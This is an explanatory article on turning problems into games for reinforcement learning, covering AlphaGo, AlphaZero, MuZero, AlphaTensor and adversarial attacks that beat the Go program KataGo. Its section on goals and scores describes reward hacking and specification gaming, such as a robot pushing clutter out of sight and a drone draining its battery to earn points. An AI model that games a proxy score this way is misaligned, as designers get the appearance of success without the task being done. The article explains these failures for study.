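# Turning Problems into Games for AI, and What Goes Wrong When the Score Is Wrong

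## What it means to turn a problem into a game

In artificial intelligence research, turning a problem into a game means restating it as a set of positions, a list of allowed moves, a condition that ends play and a score. A computer program then plays the game repeatedly until it plays well. Most such programs learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The method was developed on board games but is now used well beyond them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists running data centres, controlling plasma in fusion reactors and designing computer chips among the applications of reinforcement learning. A characteristic weakness of the method is that the program gets better at whatever the score measures, which may differ from what the researcher had in mind.

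### Two meanings of "gamification"

Outside AI research, "gamification" usually means adding points, badges and leaderboards to something that is not a game, such as a jogging app or a language course. *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (Deterding, 2012) defines it as "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts", a definition Deterding and three co-authors had proposed the year before. The player is a person, and the points are meant to keep that person interested.

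When researchers turn a problem into a game for a machine, the points are the program's only information about what counts as success. They aren't there for encouragement, which a program doesn't need.

Deterding himself came to doubt whether anyone could say what a "game design element" is, because goals, rules and feedback also appear in business, psychology and health care. That overlap was inconvenient for him, but it makes the method possible for AI researchers, because a task that already has a goal, rules and feedback is nearly a game.

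AI researchers sometimes use the word "gamification." *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), by a DeepMind team, uses it as a heading for the team's work on restating basic computations as games. For example, the team turned singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into simpler parts, into a game whose Nash equilibrium is the decomposition. At a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice. The game form also makes it obvious how to split the computation among several players.

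### The parts of a game

In a small maze game, the *position* is the square where the walker stands, and the *moves* are north, south, east and west. Under the *rules*, a step into an open square changes the position, while a step into a wall leaves it the same. Each step has a *score* of −1, and play *ends* at the exit. Technical papers call the position a "state", the move an "action" and the score a "reward". The software that keeps track of the position, carries out the moves and returns the score is called the *environment*, or a *simulator* when it stands in for a physical or commercial process.

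The position has to include everything that affects what can happen next, and it is easy to leave something out. In chess, the places of the pieces are not enough. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) also counts as part of the position whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects whether castling is legal), what the last move was (which affects whether a pawn can capture *en passant*) and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (which affects whether the game is a draw).

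A *policy* is the program's rule for choosing a move in each position. The *return* is the total score of one play. A route that reaches the maze's exit in four steps has a return of −4, and one that takes six steps has a return of −6, so a program trained to maximize the return learns to take the shorter route.

The *value* of a position is the expected return from there under a given policy. The starting square has a value of −4 under a policy that always takes the short route, −6 under one that always takes the long route, and −5 under one that tosses a coin at the start. A position's value can also be calculated from the reward for the next step and the value of the position it leads to. After one step along the short route, the remaining value is −3, so the starting value is the −1 for that step plus −3. Learning methods rely heavily on this relation because it lets a program judge a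 move by the position it leads to, without playing every game to the end.

Many designers also count later points for less, which is called *discounting*. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the scores at successive steps, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the four-step route returns −3.44 and the six-step route −4.69, so the order stays the same. Discounting matters more under a different scoring rule. Suppose the exit pays +1 and steps cost nothing. Without discounting, every route that gets out returns exactly 1, and a walker who wanders for 400 steps does as well as one who leaves in four. With γ = 0.9 the four-step route returns 0.73 and the six-step route 0.59, and haste pays again. Discounting also keeps the total finite when play never ends: a point per step for ever adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9.

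Arthur Samuel's checkers program used an early relative of this device. Two kings can beat one from almost any position, so when the program looked ahead, every path led to a win and it had no basis for choosing the most direct one. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes the fix, which was to reduce the size of the score slightly for each move of look-ahead. A quick win then scores higher than a slow one, and a slow loss scores higher than a quick one. Samuel reported that several of his early attempts at learning failed because he had not handled this properly.

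### Recasting a problem that does not look like a game

A maze is nearly a game already, but most problems take more work to turn into one. Xu and Lieberherr (2019), in *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, show what that work can involve, using a puzzle about a ladder and some identical jars. A tester wants to find the highest rung from which a dropped jar survives, and can reuse each jar until it breaks. The problem is to find the tallest ladder for which the tester can always identify that rung with a given number of jars and drops.

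The question involves no opponent, so Xu and Lieberherr added one. One player proposes a height. The other can accept the proposal and try to refute it, or reject it as too low, in which case the two swap roles and play on a ladder one level taller. The player defending the height is the tester, who names a level to drop a jar from. The opponent then announces whether the jar broke, choosing whichever answer makes the tester's task harder. The tester wins by identifying the highest safe level before the jars or the drops run out. Only the correct height holds up against both responses, so a player who cannot lose has solved the puzzle.

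Xu and Lieberherr then trained a program on the game by having it play against itself. With seven jars and seven drops, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of breaking and surviving, so the puzzle can be solved for at most 128 levels. With 128 levels, the trained tester learned the best method, which starts at level 64 and halves the range with each drop. With 129, it never found a winning strategy, because none exists. A formula already gives the puzzle's answer, so they were testing the recasting rather than solving a new problem. The complete game, including proposals, needed about 80 rounds of training to settle, while the formula takes one line of arithmetic.

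The choice of moves can matter as much as the choice of opponent. *Turning Mathematics Problems into Games* (2022) applies the method to integer feasibility, the question of whether any whole numbers satisfy a given set of constraints. The player starts from one arrangement of numbers and must find a path to a winning one. An algebraic tool called a Gröbner basis supplies moves that connect the arrangements. The most basic moves are enough to win, but each makes so little progress that a single play can be extremely long, and a program learns slowly from long plays with rare successes. Winning the game solves the original problem, but a human still has to invent the right game first, "at least for now", in the paper's words.

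### Why researchers started with games

Shannon conceded that a chess program was perhaps of no practical importance, but he wanted it as a "wedge" for harder problems of a similar kind. His examples, which were bold for 1950, included routing telephone calls, translating between languages, doing symbolic mathematics, making simplified military decisions, and orchestrating a melody.

Claude Shannon argued that chess was a good place to begin because its allowed moves and final goal are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and the game's separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. People also generally believe that playing chess well takes thought, so a machine that did it would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

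Chess is also difficult. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰. No machine can work through them all, which leaves room for judgement, the ability he hoped to mechanise.

Samuel wanted a convenient way to study machine learning, and he chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him focus more on the learning. He wrote that a game removes many of the complicating details of a real-life problem. Like Shannon, he required a definite goal and definite rules. He also required existing knowledge of the activity to test the program's progress against, and enough people who knew the game to follow what the program was doing. He noted that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules. He thought a program might learn the rules itself,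 but that this complication could be left for later.

### Which problems qualify

The best-known modern statement of what makes a problem suitable comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, called games "the perfect proving ground" and gave three conditions for taking a method beyond them. He explained them more fully in a conversation with James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026):

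- One can describe the problem as, or convert it into, a massive combinatorial space, meaning a huge set of options built up from many small choices. The game of Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions.
- There is enough data to learn a model of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. Ideally there are both.
- There is a clear objective to minimise or maximise. In a game that is winning or the score; in a natural system it might be the system's free energy.

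Hassabis added that many problems fit. His main example is protein folding, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. An average protein has around 10³⁰⁰ conceivable shapes, and biologists had already determined about 150,000 structures by experiment. Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, makes the same case in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*.

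The example shows that the conditions also fit problems that aren't games. AlphaFold, the company's protein program, learned mainly from known structures, not by playing move by move. Someone also has to choose the "clear objective", and there can be more than one sensible choice. Hassabis's general example for natural systems is lowest free energy, while Kohli names accuracy to the width of an atom, which anyone can measure against an experiment.

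Hassabis's wording also allows for converting a problem into the right form, and much of the difficulty lies in that conversion. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of the company's fifteen years of work on games, says that the company's systems could master any game given a clear objective and enough training, but that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". Samuel had made part of this point in 1959. Google DeepMind has responded by building SIMA, a program that plays video games from the picture on the screen and follows instructions in ordinary language instead of pursuing a high score. This lets people ask for a wider range of things, but a person or a piece of software must still decide whether the program did what the instruction asked.

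### The goal and the score

Short of an outright win, Samuel's checkers program scored a position mainly by how many more pieces it had than its opponent. Samuel pointed out that reversing the sign of that one term would make the same program play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces. Further learning would only make it better at losing them, even though the learning procedure was working correctly.

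School homework has the same structure. A teacher wants pupils to learn the material. This is the *intended goal*, meaning what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The teacher cannot see learning directly and so marks the homework. The mark is a *proxy score*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Suppose one pupil works through the exercises and gets 8 out of 10, while another copies a friend's answers, learns less and gets 10. A proxy score that ranks some behaviours differently from the intended goal is a *misspecified objective*, and earning a high score in a way that defeats the goal is *reward hacking*.

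A score can be crude, or in the wrong units, and still work if it ranks the options correctly. If each step in the maze scored −2 instead of −1, every return would double and the best route would stay the same.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the example of copied homework to introduce the title term, which means behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute such behaviour to how designers specify the task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. They also observe that whether it counts as a failure depends on the designer's goal. A researcher who uses a video game only to test whether an algorithm can learn may be pleased when it wins through a loophole, because finding one takes a capable algorithm. For a designer who needs the task done, the same behaviour is a failure.

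The homework problem can also arise with machines. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose designer wants everything put back where it belongs, but whose score measures only visible clutter. The robot can get a full score by pushing things under the table. The researchers write that such methods give "what you asked for but not what you wanted".

A program trained on a flawed score still improves on that score, so the score alone cannot reveal the flaw. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the score used in training. In one of its examples, a drone earns points for giving users network coverage and learns to hover near them while its battery runs dangerously low. The points would rise steadily, and only a separate battery log would show the trouble. Similarly, a teacher can use a supervised exam to catch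 students who copy, although an exam mark is also a proxy.

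## How a program learns to win: learned evaluation, search and self-play

Most game-playing programs combine tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. They need the evaluation function because the search can't follow every line to the end of the game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this pairing to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it, with a hand-written evaluation function. Other programs, starting with Samuel's, learned to evaluate positions from play, and over sixty years researchers removed one human contribution after another.

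### Learning to judge a position

Samuel's checkers program rated a position by adding up features of the board, such as the piece advantage, with a weight on each. Samuel chose the features, but the program adjusted the weights. It rated a position, looked a few moves ahead, and rated it again based on the positions it found there. Then it shifted the weights to bring the first rating closer to the second, which is usually more accurate because it comes from nearer the end of the game. The method relies on the link between the values of successive positions seen in the maze. It is now called temporal-difference learning, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, traces it to a checkers program.

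In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied the rule to backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, replaced the weighted list with a small neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that turns a description of the board into an estimate of who will win. It learned by self-play, so nobody had to supply expert games or work out how the features combine. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes its play as superhuman. The paper also reports that the same method did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case. The dice may have helped by leading play into a wide variety of positions and by making the value change smoothly from one position to the next.

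Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind also wanted to remove the hand-made description of the position. Their program, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), played seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen. For each possible move it estimated Q, the expected return from making that move and then playing as well as possible. After each move, the training rule moved the estimate towards the points just earned plus the discounted best Q on the next screen. DQN also stored its past experience and trained on random samples of it, because consecutive screens are so alike that learning from them in order can make the estimates go wrong. Using the same network design and training settings for all seven games, it beat every earlier learning method on six and an expert human player on three.

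Mnih and colleagues did make one change to the games. Atari scores run on very different scales, which makes it hard to use the same training settings for every game, so during training they turned every positive reward into +1 and every negative reward into −1, and left zeros alone. Suppose a player has time to shoot either two small targets worth 10 points each or one rare ship worth 200. The ship would add far more to the real score, but in training the two targets would earn a total reward of 2 and the ship only 1.

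Clipping therefore gave DQN a misspecified objective. Its designers wrote that this could hurt performance, because clipping erased the difference between large and small rewards. They accepted the risk in exchange for stable learning, and they tested the program on the real, unclipped scores, so any damage would have shown up in the results. Clipping evidently didn't matter much for most of these seven games, but it would in a game where pursuing rare, large rewards means giving up small ones.

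### From human games to self-play

These methods took longer to work for Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 turns for a game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go either. Progress came first from Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining every reply. Plaat recalls that this looked strange to researchers who had been taught that a program must try every move, because one that looks harmless may hide an attack.

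DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* proposed moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250 possible moves, and a *value network* evaluated positions, so the search could stop before the end of the game. The policy network was first trained to imitate people, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, and it learned to predict the human player's move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

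The value network learned to predict the winner from a board position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's result without evaluating the position. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a different game.

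AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Programmers no longer had to specify what a good Go position looks like, but AlphaGo still relied on human games and some hand-made features.

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play, starting from random moves. Its only input was the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its designers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network improved faster at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day and ended up stronger. The self-taught program learned "ladders", long capturing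 sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

For the next program, AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go, including its use of the board's symmetry. A Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, but a chess board doesn't. They ran the same algorithm, with almost identical settings, on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and reported the results in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

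### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move (together called **p**) and a value *v* between −1 and +1, which estimates the game's result for the player about to move.

Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. A simulation walks down the tree of possible moves, at each position taking the move with the highest value of

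Q + cP√N/(1+n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, and P is the probability the network gives it. N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, n is the number of visits to this one, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good results. The second favours moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

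Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 36 visits in all, so √N is 6. Move A has a Q of 0.1, a P of 0.6 and 30 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.2, a P of 0.2 and 3 visits. (Other moves took the remaining three.)

- A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 6/31, or about 0.22.
- B scores 0.2 + 0.2 × 6/4, or 0.5.

The search tries B next, although the network rated A three times as likely. If both averages stayed the same and the search tried no other moves, it would keep choosing B until B also had 30 visits, then return to A.

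When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the resulting *v* to update the average and visit count of every move on the path to that position. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead. Averaging lets many small errors cancel out, whereas older chess programs pass back only the value of the best line for each side, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move.

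After 800 simulations, the program turns each move's share of the visits into a new set of probabilities, **π**, and in training it picks its move at random according to them. Visit counts are a better guide than Q because one lucky evaluation can give a move a high average, but the search visits a move hundreds of times only if it continues to look good. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position so that the search may try any legal move.

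The game runs to its end and produces a result, *z*, of +1, 0 or −1. Each position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, **π** and *z*, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network predicted 0.4, the term is 0.36 if the player won and 1.96 if the player lost. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. If the search split its visits 75 to 25 between two moves and the network gave each move 50%, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities are also 75% and 25%. The third term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing large, which discourages memorising. The constant k is small.

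The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle starts again. This works because search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero team's tests, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

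### What the loop requires

AlphaZero needs the exact rules, because its search must work out the position each imagined move would lead to. It also needs each game's final result, *z*, which is its only information about the goal. And it needs to play many games, using few resources for each. Silver and colleagues used 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go, and 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. The method also suits games in which both players can see the whole position, unlike poker.

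MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), relaxed the first requirement by searching without being given the rules. It learned a model that takes an internal summary of the position and a possible move, and predicts the next summary and the reward, meaning the points earned. The summary only has to lead to correct predictions of the reward, the value and the move that search would choose, because those are what planning uses, so it doesn't need to resemble a board.

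MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record average score across 57 Atari games. Its learned model of Go still worked well when the program searched for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In the Atari games, the gains from extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. People no longer had to write the rules into the search, but training still needed a real game to carry out MuZero's moves and return the score.

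Even in board games, the designers made some choices about how to decide the result. AlphaZero's training counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. In Go, people usually stop when both sides can see who owns what, then agree which stones are "dead", meaning bound to be captured, and remove them. A program playing millions of games against itself can't make that agreement, and early in training it may stop before ownership is settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final board. Each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. AlphaGo Zero's formal matches used Chinese rules.

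Researchers have since applied the loop to other problems they could make fit these requirements. AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and researchers have used MuZero for video compression. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

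In a two-player game, self-play should help a program remove its weaknesses, since its own copy can win by exploiting them. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far self-play falls short of this in practice by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a version of the AlphaZero loop.

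An attacking program was trained to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not read its internal numbers. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

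The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker fenced off one corner and left scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo had far more territory. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead, giving KataGo an easy win. Under the computer scoring rule the stones stayed on the board, so the area around them counted for neither player and the attacker won with its corner.

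KataGo's pass was a real blunder under the rules of that game. Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that KataGo was playing by human conventions and the attack exploited a technicality. KataGo has optional features for ending games the human way, but they were switched off. It had trained on several sets of rules, receives the current set as an input, and had seen this one at least as often as any other. Still, the attack depended entirely on the scoring rule and was easy to block. Once the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games.

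Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, which found a weakness unrelated to passing. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search.

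More search reduced KataGo's losses to the attacker but did not prevent them. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Averaging over many positions probably helps less here because the network misjudges the ring in the same direction at almost every position the search visits.

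The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to ordinary amateurs. Its trick is simple enough for people to learn. An expert player on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

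The score was correct throughout, because +1 meant a win and the attacker really won. The problem was which positions the training games contained. A network learns to judge the positions that come up, and two copies of a player with the same blind spot have little reason to build a ring and surround it. A high win rate in self-play is therefore good evidence of strength against similar opponents but weak evidence of strength against others. Self-play can also leave gaps in what a program learns about problems with no opponent, but in those problems no adversary steers the program towards the gaps.

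### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

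Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the others alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the neighbourhood design might be the cause, because a rule for judging small groups might fail on large ones. The researchers tested every defence against a newly trained or adapted attacker.

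| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
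| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack shows how specific these blind spots can be. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. It makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. The original attacker, which plays worse than an amateur, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer without any training against one. The type of network is therefore unlikely to be the cause, which leaves self-play training, or deep learning more generally, as the main suspect.

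After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker almost all the time, given at least modest search, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known, fixed attack is easy, but the defences did not generalise. A human player can answer the various rings in much the same way, but a network that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next. The attackers also needed much less computing than the defenders, 26% as much for the final attacker in the nine rounds and under 5% for the separately trained one.

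Tseng and colleagues think a program might become secure if it trained against enough different attacks, and that the obstacle is the computing needed to find them. In the nine rounds, the attacker's side used 18 times as much computing as the defender's. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. The original AlphaGo did a little of this by drawing its opponents at random from its own earlier versions, so that it would not adapt too closely to its current self. AlphaZero dropped that step and always played its latest network.

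## Algorithm design as a game: matrix multiplication and sorting

Researchers can turn algorithm design into a single-player game. The position is the part of the algorithm written so far, each move adds a step, and the score rewards correct, efficient algorithms. DeepMind used this approach to build AlphaTensor (2022), which looks for ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev (2023), which looks for ways to sort short lists. Both learn through versions of the AlphaZero loop, in which a neural network guides a tree search and trains on the results. Because there is no opponent to beat, the quality of the algorithms they find depends heavily on whether the score describes a good algorithm.

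### Matrix multiplication as a table

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Take two 2×2 matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, numbered along the rows. Their product has the entries

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

The schoolbook method follows these formulas and uses eight multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) encodes the task as a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, with a row for each a, a column for each b and a layer for each c. An entry is 1 if the product of its a and b is part of its c, and 0 otherwise. The table for 2×2 matrices has 64 entries, eight of them 1s. It depends only on the size of the matrices, not on the numbers in them.

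This table is the starting position of their game, TensorGame. A move consists of three lists of coefficients, one each for the a's, the b's and the c's. Together they describe a single multiplication, of a combination of a's by a combination of b's, and the outputs that use the result. The environment subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the table. Each move scores −1, and play ends when every entry is zero.

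The schoolbook method removes one 1 per move and scores −8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that scores −7, which later turned out to be the best possible. Deza, Liu and Khalil (2023), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears*, set out its seven multiplications:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
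- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The outputs are c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. Unwanted products cancel. For example, m₁ adds a₁b₄ to c₁, and subtracting m₅ removes it.

Strassen's moves look bad at first because any of the seven, played first, raises the number of non-zero entries in the table from eight to at least ten. Playing m₁ clears two of the 1s but puts −1 in six places that held 0, which raises the count to twelve. A player who always left as few non-zero entries as possible would end up with the schoolbook method. To find Strassen's method, a player needs some sense of where a messy position leads, which AlphaZero gets from its value estimate and search.

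Fawzi and colleagues also cap the number of moves. If the table is not empty at the cap, the player loses extra points equal to an upper estimate of the number of moves still needed to empty it. If the cap were seven, a player using the schoolbook method would stop with one 1 left on the table. Without the penalty, it would score −7, the same as Strassen's algorithm, even though its own algorithm gets one output wrong. The penalty of 1 lowers its score to −8.

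A play that reaches zero also proves that the algorithm is correct. If subtracting the moves leaves only zeros, the moves must add up to the starting table. The algorithm therefore gives the right outputs for every pair of matrices of that size, and nobody has to test it on samples. The coefficients are small whole numbers, for example from −2 to 2, so checking the result involves no rounding error.

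### Why one multiplication matters

Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight, and the saving compounds for larger matrices. The method always multiplies a's by b's in that order, so it still works when each entry is itself a smaller matrix, called a block. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method uses seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of 64.

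Each doubling of the matrix size thus requires 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) multiplications with the schoolbook method and 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) with Strassen's. For N×N matrices, the counts grow as N³ and as N to the power log₂7, about 2.81. A method that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications gives an exponent of log R / log n.

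The order of multiplication matters here because swapping two matrices usually changes their product. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) describes a little-known method by Winograd that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but it works only when the order of multiplying entries doesn't matter, as with ordinary numbers. It fails when the entries are themselves matrix blocks, so it can't be applied recursively to reduce the number of multiplications further on larger matrices. TensorGame excludes such methods because every move multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination of entries from the second.

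The score also ignores additions. Mårtensson and Stankovski Wagner (2026), in *On Why and How to Minimize the Arithmetic Complexity*, count four additions for the schoolbook 2×2 method and 18 for Strassen's. Multiplying a single pair of 2×2 matrices therefore takes 25 operations with Strassen's method and 12 with the schoolbook method. Strassen's method takes fewer operations on large blocks, because adding two 1,000×1,000 blocks takes a million operations, while multiplying them the schoolbook way takes about two billion. The number of multiplications is therefore a proxy score that suits very large matrices.

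### How AlphaTensor learned to play

In most interesting cases, TensorGame has more than 10¹² possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. For 3×3 matrices, a move is three lists of nine coefficients, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3²⁷ moves, or about 7.6 trillion. AlphaTensor can't list them all, so its network proposes a sample of moves at each position, and the search chooses among those.

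Short winning plays for a given table are also hard to find, so Fawzi and colleagues worked backwards. They picked moves at random and added them up to make a table, which gave them a starting position with a known way to reach zero. They made 5 million of these examples and trained the network partly to imitate them and partly on its own games. This mixture did much better than either kind of training alone, even though the random tables have different properties from the real ones. The examples played a similar role to the human games used to train the original AlphaGo, but they contained no human knowledge of the problem.

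Many different tables describe the same multiplication, and AlphaTensor played on about 100,000 of them at once. It needed to win on only one, because a win on any of them converts into an ordinary algorithm. Its search gave more weight than AlphaZero's to the best results the network predicted were possible, since one short game is enough. A single network learned every size up to 5×5, and training took about a week.

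### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on the best known algorithms for several matrix sizes. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications. Strassen's method applied twice uses 49, and Fawzi and colleagues knew of no earlier improvement on it in the 50 years since its discovery. When the new method is applied recursively to n×n matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.778. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications. The previous best was 80, and the schoolbook method takes 100.

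The 47-multiplication method does not carry over to ordinary numbers. Modulo 2, an entry of 2 counts as 0, so a player can win while the table still contains 2s that ordinary arithmetic would have to clear, and the win proves only that the method works modulo 2.

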